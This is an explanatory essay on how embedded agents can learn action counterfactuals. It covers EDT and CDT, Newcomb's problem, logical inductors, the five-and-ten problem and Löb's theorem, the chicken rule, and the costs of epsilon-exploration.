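# Decision procedures that learn from counterfactual worlds, and whether they are coherent for embedded agents

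## Agents outside and inside the world they reason about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. Almost every version compares actions by their results, most of which never happen because the agent takes only one action. An *action counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. A textbook problem includes these claims along with the payoffs. An agent that has to work them out for itself has a harder task, because it observes only the results of the actions it takes.

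In one family of proposals, an agent learns its action counterfactuals from other possible worlds in which it did take the action in question. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, objected that this works only if the environment does not also learn from those worlds. That condition is easy to grant for an agent outside its environment, but doubtful for an agent that is part of it.

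### Choosing from outside

The simplest model of choice consists of a set of actions and a function f that gives the payoff of each. The agent picks the action with the highest payoff, an operation written as arg max. If results are uncertain, the agent needs a probability distribution P_a over outcomes for each action a, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility, Σ P_a(e)·u(e), where u(e) is the value of outcome e. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this Savage decision theory, after the statistician Leonard Savage. The rule requires a P_a for every action, including the ones the agent rejects, but gives no way to obtain these distributions.

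Some agents can do this easily. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Alexei, who is playing a video game that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, so he can work out what any sequence of presses would produce. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI sends actions to an unknown environment and receives observations and rewards. It considers every computer program that could produce those observations and rewards from its actions, and discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen so far. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program weighs about a thousandth and a 20-bit program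 about a millionth. For each action it could take now, AIXI uses the remaining programs to calculate a weighted total of the rewards it would receive over the rest of its lifetime, assuming that at each later step it chooses the best action given what it has observed by then. It takes the action with the highest total.

An agent of this kind has its counterfactuals for free. A program that accepts actions as input gives an answer for any input, so to find out what a different action would bring, AIXI feeds the different action to the same programs. Which action it will actually take appears nowhere in the calculation. Its answers can still be wrong, since it may be giving weight to the wrong programs, but that is ordinary ignorance about which environment it faces, and observation can reduce it. (How well AIXI then does is a separate matter: as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the known optimality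 results for its actions assume *realizability*, that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.)

This is possible because AIXI is not part of anything it models. It is uncomputable, while the environments it considers are computable, so it is bigger than all of them and different in kind. Demski and Garrabrant use the word *dualistic* for agents that stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" that believes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The dualistic assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, as Everitt and colleagues observe, and the free counterfactuals are also the right ones there.

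### Choosing from inside

Alexei's counterpart is Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is an *embedded agent*, and Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which such agents differ from AIXI:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels. A large enough world may contain copies of the agent, or good predictions of it, and then its way of deciding is connected to the world by more than its official output.
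- They are smaller than their environment. Emmy cannot hold an exact model of the world in her head, let alone one for every way the world might be, so she cannot do what Alexei does and run the world on a different input.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves. An agent that understands its own workings may be able to infer what it is about to do.
- They consist of the same sort of parts as everything else. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the case of a machine that might overheat, where some choices take more computation than others. A model that treats the choice as an indivisible event has thrown away the information about what making it does to the machine.

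The four overlap a good deal, and the list is not meant as a partition.

Together they remove the function from actions to outcomes. Alexei's world takes his action as an input and gives a result for each one he might choose, whereas Emmy's action is one more fact about her world. The difficulty is starkest when everything is deterministic. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means for a deterministic procedure inside a deterministic environment to evaluate the actions it "could have taken". The procedure will select exactly one action. Evaluating any other requires constructing a world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it does not do, and the description of the environment does not determine how to construct that world.

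An outsider can see the function that determines what Emmy would get by acting differently, because the outsider has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can try different agents in the same surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant think that making this division is most of the task, and Emmy has to do it from inside the world, where she cannot observe her functional relationship to her surroundings.

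Putting AIXI among other agents does not make it an embedded agent either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers an AIXI whose environment contains another AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. An environment containing an AIXI is not one of these, so the agent's hypotheses exclude the world it is in. The direct fix is to stop treating actions specially and have the agent predict its own actions and observations together, as one sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies this variant, called joint AIXI, and reports both positive and negative results. It notes that people had usually assumed joint AIXI fails without proving it.

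### Two ways to fill in the missing function

If the agent is not given a P_a, it has to construct one from its beliefs. Philosophers have mostly argued over two ways of doing so, which Everitt and colleagues compare in a small model. In this model, a hidden state s of the world may influence both the agent's action a and the outcome e, and the agent has beliefs about all three.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats the action as evidence. The agent asks how good the outcome is likely to be given that it takes a, which is the *conditional expectation* of its utility, and picks the action for which this is highest. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) treats the action as an intervention. The agent imagines reaching into the world and setting the action to a, which severs whatever normally causes the action and leaves everything not downstream of it as it was. Written out, the two distributions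 over outcomes are

EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

and they differ in one factor. An EDT agent revises its opinion of the hidden state in the light of the action it is considering; a CDT agent does not. If the action tells the agent nothing about the hidden state, the two agree.

They differ on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor has guessed the choice and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

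| | Predictor filled the box | Predictor left it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent treats taking one box as strong evidence that the box is full. It values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent starts with a fixed probability p that the box is full, which its choice doesn't change. It values taking one box at p × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000 more, whatever p is, so it takes both. CDT agents receive $11,000 on average.

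The predictor need not be nearly that accurate. EDT favours one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%, the point at which its values for the two choices are equal. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the structure is common in real life, since employers guess at employees' honesty, and spouses at each other's faithfulness, somewhat better than chance. A *Newcomblike problem* is any problem in which the payoff depends on a prediction or copy of the agent as well as on its action.

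Newcomb's problem does not settle the matter in favour of EDT. The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already there or not, and either way both boxes together hold more than one. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. EDT also looks foolish in some other cases. In one, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent is holding a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence of one, so an EDT agent puts the kitten down. Most people side with the CDT agent, which pets it.

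When an agent acts repeatedly or in response to information, its *policy* is the rule that fixes its action for every observation it might make. A predictor may respond to the whole policy, including the parts that concern observations the agent never makes, so evaluating single actions and evaluating policies can lead to different choices. Everitt and colleagues found two ways to extend EDT to sequences of actions, one treating the agent's next action as the evidence and the other treating its entire policy as the evidence, but only one way to extend CDT. Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

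### Beliefs for an agent that cannot think everything through

Both rules take probabilities as given, but ordinary probability theory requires certainty about every logical truth, so an agent that knew its own source code would already have to be certain of what that code outputs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner without this defect, the *logical inductor*, as a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for it on that day. A slow theorem-prover publishes more and more proofs. Traders are strategies that buy and sell at the posted prices, and each must be efficient, meaning that it can compute its day-n strategy in time polynomial in n. If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader who bought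 one share a day would risk a limited sum until the proof appeared, and from then on would make 50 cents a day without end. A trader *exploits* the market if the plausible values of its holdings, meaning those the theorem-prover has not yet ruled out, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits, and the paper gives an algorithm for building one.

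That single requirement guarantees that the price of every sentence converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If some efficient method generates a series of theorems, the inductor comes to price the nth theorem near $1 by day n, even if its proof arrives much later. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor comes to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. It also learns its own prices. A sentence can refer to its own price ("this sentence costs less than 50 cents today"), and if traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would clear the market. The definition therefore makes traders respond continuously to prices, which ensures that a clearing price exists. The guarantees have limits that matter for decisions. They hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long, and the inductor does not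 choose which questions it works on. Garrabrant and colleagues can also guarantee nothing about its answers to questions of the form "what if this false sentence were true?" Once the theorem-prover has refuted a sentence, such as "I take the other action" for a deterministic agent, the sentence's price goes to zero and probabilities conditional on it need not be sensible.

### What it would take to be coherent

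A procedure for learning action counterfactuals can be coherent in at least four distinct senses, and much of the disagreement about such procedures comes from people meaning different things by "coherent".

1. The procedure's beliefs about untaken actions are well defined. Conditional expectations fail this when the agent is certain of its action, since conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero.
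2. Nobody can Dutch-book it. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money for certain. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that the classical version of this test is too harsh for any limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent does not can already run such a book. Immunity to efficient traders is the weaker version that a limited agent can hope to pass.
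3. It would not replace itself. An agent is *reflectively stable* if, given the chance to swap its decision procedure for another, it would keep the one it has.
4. It learns to do as well as the situation allows.

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an agent is wrongly convinced that every action except its usual one is worthless. This belief is well defined, and a bookmaker cannot profit from it, because a bet on what happens if the agent acts differently is called off when the agent acts as usual. Yet the agent may keep choosing the worse option forever, as in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent takes $5 when it could have had $10.

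In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes at the moment of choice. But the day before the prediction, it would rewrite itself as a one-boxer, because doing so then would *cause* the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. CDT therefore fails the third test by its own standards.

EDT also does badly in a case that Soares and Fallenstein describe. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly, sends it a demand for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. The program knows all this. When the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is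 evidence that there is one, so an EDT program pays, preferring to lose $100 million rather than $150 million. Programs that pay lose $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for programs that refuse. Strictly speaking, this is not a Dutch book, because every probability the program holds is accurate, but the program loses the money despite being consistent.

People argue most about the fourth test, because "as well as the situation allows" needs a standard. Someone who favours taking both boxes can say that the CDT agent got the most its situation allowed, because the box was empty before it chose. Someone who favours taking one box thinks the million was available to any agent disposed to leave the $1,000 behind. Both rely on an action counterfactual, so we can't use the test alone to settle which counterfactuals are right.

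An agent that hopes to learn the consequences of an action from other worlds can draw on four kinds of world. In the first, the agent took the action as exploration, which it does with some small probability to see the result. In the second, its private random bits, which affect nothing except through its action, came out differently and led it to act otherwise. In the third, a simpler version of the agent made the choice in its place. In the fourth, the agent observed something else, and its policy called for a different action.

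## Why an agent that knows its own action loses its counterfactuals

An agent could try to work out the consequences of each action from what it already knows before looking to other worlds. For an embedded agent, that knowledge may include its own source code. If the agent can infer from the code which action it will take, it knows that it will not take any other. Ordinary ways of reasoning about what would happen if it did give either no answer or a useless one.

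### The five-and-ten problem

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10, but several natural designs for an agent that can reason about itself do not reliably do so.

Suppose the agent compares conditional expectations, and it is already certain that it will take the $5. To value the $10, it needs the probability of each result B given the action A:

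P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

P(A) is 0, and P(B and A) cannot be larger, so P(B | A) is 0 / 0, which is undefined. The agent therefore cannot calculate a value for the $10 to compare with the $5, even though it has no reason to think the $10 is bad.

Logic avoids the division, because "if A, then B" has a truth value even when A is false. In classical logic the sentence is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get $10" is true, and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true as well. Demski and Garrabrant give a small example of what this does to an agent that decides by searching for proofs. A() is the agent, U() is the universe, and the arrow means "if … then":

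```
A():
    search at length for a proof of any sentence of this form,
    with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10:
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
    if a proof turns up in which x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                           return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The agent and the universe are programs that can each refer to the other's source code, by a standard technique called quining. The universe pays out whatever the agent picks. The agent searches for a proof that the $5 is worth more than the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the $5 is not worth more.

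### Löb's theorem and the proof

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns proof systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. One might expect such a system to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every sentence P. Löb's theorem is that it can do so only for the sentences it can already prove. With □P for "P is provable":

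if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself, "if S is provable, then P". Suppose the system has proved □P → P. If S were provable, the system could also prove that S is provable, and from those two facts it could derive P. So if S is provable, then P is provable, and by the assumption P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if S is provable, then P", which is S. S is therefore provable, the system can prove that it is, and P follows.

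In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The proof is as follows.

1. Assume that P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof of P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe runs the agent, gets 5 and pays 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. The second half of P begins with a false condition, so it is true too.
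5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if P is provable, then P is true. They use nothing except the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry them out.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P, now without any assumption.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(The agent's search is finite, so strictly speaking the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. One exists.)

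This reasoning contains no logical error. Both P and the more sensible sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" are true, because the agent does not take the $10. Thinking for longer does not help, since an agent that gives up early takes the $10 by default, while a more thorough agent ends up with $5.

### Why 5 and not 10

A reader commenting on *Decision Theory*, the forum version of the same material by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), asked why the agent can't instead prove Q, the mirror image of P, and take the $10. Q is the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 0, and if it takes the 10 it gets 10". Demski replied that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code. This agent looks for a proof that 5 beats 10, and takes the 10 only if it finds none. If the two numbers in its code were swapped, the same reasoning would make it take the $10.

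The attempt to prove Q fails at step 2. The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 is better, and takes the 10 only if it finds no such proof. So even assuming Q is provable, the system can't prove that the agent takes the 10 without ruling out a conflicting proof in favour of the 5. That would require the system to prove its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do. It therefore cannot prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true".

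A more even-handed agent could accept any proof about what the two actions lead to and take the better one, but its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the universe is so simple that the non-spurious proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer as the universe gets more complicated. If U() is a long, complicated program that happens to give the same results, the shortest proof is a spurious one that avoids working through the program. In the comments, Demski worries that people who build theorem provers do not normally expect the search order to affect which theorems are *true*, so somebody could easily use a prover that happens to favour the $5.

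*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how search order affects the choices of one class of agents. Such an agent considers each action in turn, goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, and stores the first payoff it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and it checks a payoff of $5 first for taking the $5 and a payoff of $0 first for taking the $10. If the system could prove that the agent does not take the $10, it could also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent would then store $0 for the $10 and $5 for the $5, and would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the system can prove that the agent does not take the $10, so the agent takes the $5. If the agent had checked a payoff of $10 first for taking the $10, it would have stored the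 correct payoff and taken the $10.

The argument requires both that a proof exists and that the system can prove the agent will find it before any competing proof. The system therefore needs some information about the search order. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this particular self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that relies on proofs.

### The same failure without proofs

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the same behaviour in an agent that uses the market prices of a logical inductor, which suggests that the behaviour is not just a quirk of formal logic. The agent faces the five-and-ten problem once a day. It checks the market's expected payoff conditional on taking the 5 and conditional on taking the 10, and picks accordingly.

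Garrabrant's construction starts with one trader that owns most of the wealth in the market. The trader's bets hold the price of "the payoff, given that the agent takes the 5" at its correct value, and the price of "the payoff, given that the agent takes the 10" at something much lower, say zero. The agent sees these prices and takes the 5. The bets conditional on the 5 were accurate, and the market cancels the bets conditional on the 10 and refunds their stakes because the agent did not take the 10. The trader has lost nothing and does the same the next day.

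Other traders can bet against the absurd price, but they cannot make money by doing so. Suppose the market prices "the agent gets $10, given that it takes the 10" at 1 cent. A trader can bet against this price by buying one share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10" and selling a hundredth of a share in "the agent takes the 10". The sale covers the cost of the purchase. If the agent ever took the 10, the trader would make 99 cents. But the agent takes the 5, so both sentences are false, neither share pays out, and the trader breaks even. It never gains the wealth it needs to move the price. The market meets the definition of a logical inductor throughout, since no efficient trader exploits it.

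This construction shows that the definition permits such an inductor, not that a typical inductor behaves this way. When a commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether the rich trader was representative, the reply was that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people analyse the worst case instead. Another comment was that an inductor gets this problem right if it obeys the rules of propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved. That helps only where the agent can prove what its actions lead to, so the construction matters for the harder cases, in which the agent has to generalise from experience.

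Demski and Garrabrant call beliefs of this kind *spurious counterfactuals*. The agent believes an action is bad, so it never takes the action or gets the observation that would correct the belief. In the market case, the belief is false and survives for lack of evidence. In the proof case, avoiding the action makes the sentence true, but only because an if-then sentence with a false condition always counts as true.

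If the agent believed that taking the $10 would yield $20, it would take it and discover the error, but if it believes that taking the $10 would yield nothing, it never takes it and the error survives. This also explains why people seem immune to the problem. Suppose you know that you will take the $10, and someone asks what would happen if you took the $5. You may give a silly answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", but it does no harm because the $5 is the worse option and you were right to reject it. The formal agent makes equally silly predictions about the better option and has no way of noticing that they are wrong.

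### Was the agent just badly written?

Ian Televan, another commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, did not see why the example is a problem. The agent's code returns 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and 10 otherwise. It contains no instruction to maximise anything, so an agent that returns 5 is doing what its author wrote and has not failed.

Demski accepted that the program does not compute an arg max incorrectly. But an embedded agent does not receive a function from actions to payoffs, so its task could not have been to compute one. Its task is to do well, and it gets $5 when it could have had $10. He added that the code looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't heard of spurious proofs, and that something like it was once seriously proposed.

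The objection is fair to the first program but applies to little else. Benson-Tilsen's agent picks the action with the highest payoff it has proved, and Garrabrant's agent chooses using the market's conditional expectations. Both agents can therefore take the $5 even though they try to maximise.

Televan made a better point about how people consider options they would never take. When he imagines taking the worse option, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never do it. Demski agreed and said the open problem is to define a kind of blindness that reliably gives good results. The five-and-ten problem disappears if the agent can separate itself from its environment and think only about the environment. Benson-Tilsen similarly remarks that in a universe that responds only to the agent's output, the agent could ask what would happen if a program that always takes the 10 replaced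 it, and the answer would be correct. He does not use this method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves and act on what they deduce.

Simply ignoring every proof about its own action doesn't work for an agent that has a copy, because proofs about the copy can give it the same information. In another exchange in the comments, Garrabrant described two agents with the same source code, each choosing between 5 and 10, and a checker that pays them both nothing if they choose differently. Each agent ignores every proof about its own action, and Garrabrant assumes that it takes the 5 if its remaining proofs conflict. Suppose it is provable that the twin takes the 5. Then the agent can prove that taking the 10 pays nothing, because the choices would differ. It can also prove that the twin always does the same as it does, so that taking the 10 pays $10. These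 proofs conflict, so the agent takes the 5, and so does its twin. This reasoning makes "if it is provable that the twin takes the 5, then the twin takes the 5" provable as well. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the twin takes the 5, so both agents take the 5.

### Adding uncertainty

Perhaps the problem arises only when the agent is certain of its action. A real machine can know its source code perfectly and still be unsure that its hardware will run the code correctly. It should therefore give every action at least a small probability, which avoids the division by zero.

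Demski and Garrabrant think uncertainty often fails to solve this problem. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the spurious argument about the case where it is in one. Uncertainty also makes the conditional expectation well defined, but not necessarily reasonable. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent goes left *because* of this reasoning, something has gone wrong, since the right-hand path may be pleasant.

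Making damage less likely does not help. Suppose the agent goes right only when a cosmic ray damages it, which happens with probability ε. The probability that it is damaged, given that it goes right, is ε / ε = 1 for any ε above zero. Its estimate of what happens if it goes right is therefore an estimate of what happens when it is damaged, and not of what would happen if it went right while working normally.

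A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested a form of this repair for the market version, which was to add traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, so that the rich trader would start to lose. The reply was that the rich trader would not lose, because the market refunds a conditional bet whenever the condition fails, however likely traders thought the condition was. The rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, so the agent's being unsure whether it will is not enough. This is the idea behind epsilon-exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action with some small probability.

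### The chicken rule

For agents that rely on proofs there is a repair that does work, within limits. Vladimir Nesov proposed it in 2011, and it has the agent contradict any proof about what it will do. With two actions, an agent that proves it will take one of them takes the other. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent three steps:

1. If the proof system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
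2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff u such that the system proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". The agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given sentence has a proof.

Suppose the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. Then the first step never applies. If the system proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. The system also cannot prove the spurious sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". It can prove from the universe's source code that taking the $10 pays $10, and the two sentences together would imply that the agent does not take the $10, which it cannot prove. Only the correct sentences are left,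 so the agent takes the $10. The agent is still a deterministic program, and it is still a fact that it does not take the $5, but the rule prevents the proof system from proving that fact.

Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code. His agent takes one box because "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000" is provable from the code of the universe. So the rule also gives sensible counterfactuals when part of the environment is a copy of the agent, even if nobody has pointed out the copy.

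Benson-Tilsen proved that only one search order guarantees the best action for agents of his type when the designer knows which payoffs are possible but not which action leads to which. The agent must try the highest possible payoff first for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because if the system could prove that the agent avoids an action, the agent would immediately find a vacuous proof that the action yields the maximum payoff, and would take it.

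The limits are fairly severe.

- No computer can implement a halting oracle, and Slepnev's agent simply gives up if some action has no provable payoff.
- Garrabrant notes in the comments on *Decision Theory* that the rule assumes a system that draws every conclusion available to it. A less orderly prover might never prove "I take the 5" but might prove "I take the 5, and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule would not react to that sentence, and the Löb argument could run through it.
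- With probabilities in place of proofs, the natural version of the rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may do no more than push the probability up to an infinitesimal.
- The agent is deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen does not know whether it would delete the rule from its source code if it had the chance, so its reflective stability is an open question.

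Demski recommends a variant without an explicit chicken step, in which the agent looks for the proof with the highest payoff rather than accepting any proof. But he adds that this variant does badly on a problem called Troll Bridge.

### Reasoning about the logically impossible

The chicken rule protects an agent from one kind of bad conditional but does not define a good one. If a deterministic program returns 5, then "the program returns 10" is logically impossible, and a sentence about what would follow from it is a *counterpossible*. People seem able to reason about such things. Computer scientists can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their description would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP, even though anything would then formally follow from P = NP. In *Two Attempts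 to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try to turn this ability into a decision procedure. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

The first attempt extends the graphs that causal decision theory uses. In an ordinary causal graph the two players' actions are separate nodes, so changing one does not affect the other, and defecting looks $1 better whatever the other player does. Soares and Fallenstein add a node for the algorithm that both players run. Setting this node changes both actions, so cooperating yields $2 and defecting yields only $1. Such a graph is hard to derive from a description of the world, because the agent would have to recognise that two physical processes implement the same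 algorithm, even if one of them is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. An opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise needs an even more complicated graph. Nobody has a rule for how a change should spread from one algorithm to others that are only correlated with it, such as an opponent with an imperfect model of the agent.

The second attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. For each outcome, from best to worst, the procedure goes through the actions and returns the first one that Peano arithmetic proves leads to that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, it finds no proof that either action gives $3, then finds a proof that cooperating gives $2, and cooperates. It never needs to locate the agent in its environment, but it can fail when applied to a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1,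 and the program always returns Low. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med, and so proves that if it returned Med it would get 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action. Applied to itself, the procedure avoids this mistake for the same reason that Benson-Tilsen's best-first agent does. Soares and Fallenstein still find the failure on other programs troubling, and doubt that logical implication is the right way to interpret "what would happen if".

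The proof-based procedure also needs to prove an outcome for each good action, which may be impossible when the environment is random. The natural replacement is the expected payoff conditional on the program returning a given action. If the program does not return that action, the condition has probability zero, so the agent again divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein are not certain that a satisfactory general method for counterpossibles exists.

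## Worlds in which the agent explored

An agent that never takes the $10 never finds out what the $10 is worth, so the simplest remedy is to make it take the $10 now and then. Under *epsilon-exploration*, the agent takes each action with some small probability, whatever it believes about the results. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and explores 1% of the time. Each day it does the following:

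1. With probability 1%, it picks one of the two bills at random and takes it.
2. Otherwise, it compares the expected payoff given each action and takes the bill for which this is higher.

This is enough to bankrupt the rich trader in Garrabrant's market, who could underprice the 10 without losing money as long as the agent never took it. If the price of "the agent gets $10, given that it takes the 10" is 1 cent, whoever bets against the rich trader makes 99 cents each time the agent takes the 10 while exploring, which happens about once every 200 days. The days never run out, so these losses eventually use up the rich trader's finite money, and it can no longer hold the price down.

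Garrabrant claims in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, without giving the proof, that the exploring agent converges to taking the 10 in all but a fraction ε of cases. The precise claim is that the *lower density* of taking the 5 is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest level that the running fraction of 5s keeps returning to, so the claim, taken literally, allows long stretches in between when the agent takes the 5 more often.

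### Why the agent must not see it coming

Demski and Garrabrant add the condition that the agent must not be able to predict whether it is about to explore, and they give two reasons for it.

One problem is division by zero. If the agent can tell that today is an ordinary day and knows what it does on ordinary days, the other action has probability zero today, so the expectation conditional on that action is undefined again.

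The other reason is that the agent could otherwise disregard what it learns by exploring. Suppose it explores on every hundredth day and knows the schedule. It finds out that the $10 is worth $10 on exploration days, but it can treat the other 99 days as a different kind of case to which the lesson doesn't apply. In the market version, the rich trader would stay out of the market on every hundredth day and go on distorting prices on the rest. The agent must not be able to set the data from exploration aside, because it may have no other data about an action.

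Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. A logical inductor can also generate its own unpredictable exploration, using a sentence S that is true exactly when S's price is below 1 cent. The agent explores whenever S is true. If the price were regularly above 1 cent, S would be false on those days and traders would make money by selling it. If the price were regularly below 1 cent, S would be true and they would make money by buying it. The price therefore stays around 1 cent, and S is true about 1% of the time, on days that no efficient trader can pick out in advance.

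The "too sure" rule closely resembles the chicken rule. But an agent with a sound proof system never has to act on the chicken rule, whereas an exploring agent has to take the action because it bases its beliefs on the results.

Even then, the less often the agent explores an action, the noisier its beliefs about what would happen if it took that action. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points to a theorem about efficient estimators, under which an error in an unconditional estimate grows by a factor of 1/P(A) when the estimator conditions on A. If the agent takes the 10 with probability 0.5%, an error of 0.001 in its estimate of "I take the 10 and it goes well" becomes an error of 0.2 in its estimate of "it goes well, given that I take the 10".

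### Actions that cannot be undone

Taking the wrong bill costs $5, but other mistakes cost more. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one of which switches it off for good. It explores 1% of the time and picks at random when it does, so each decision carries a 0.5% risk of switching itself off. The chance that it survives 1,000 decisions is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7%. It has an even chance of being gone after 138 decisions. This happens even if the agent knows perfectly well what the action does, because the exploration step ignores what it knows. *Musings on Exploration* gives a short list of actions that nobody should explore into, including launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when already near the ground.

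Lowering ε doesn't solve this problem, because exploration at a uniform rate makes the agent as likely to try a fatal action as a useful one. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions, the agent would need an ε of about 0.002%. Over those decisions, it would then have only about a 1% chance of taking any particular action through exploration, including the harmless ones it wanted to learn about.

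### Exploring less and less

The agent could explore often at first and less over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a write-up of an idea of Garrabrant's, works out how fast the exploration can shrink. The probability of exploring must go to zero, or the agent never gets closer to acting optimally. But the total amount of exploration must be infinite, or a rich enough trader can pay for all the days on which the agent explores and keep a good action looking bad forever.

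An agent that explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n explores too little, because the probabilities add up to 1. Exploring with probability 1/n looks right, because 1/n goes to zero but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

This approach fails if some days matter more than others. Suppose the important days are the powers of 2. The agent explores on day 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and these probabilities have a finite sum. A rich trader can therefore distort the prices on just those days and steer the agent wrong each time, while losing only a limited amount.

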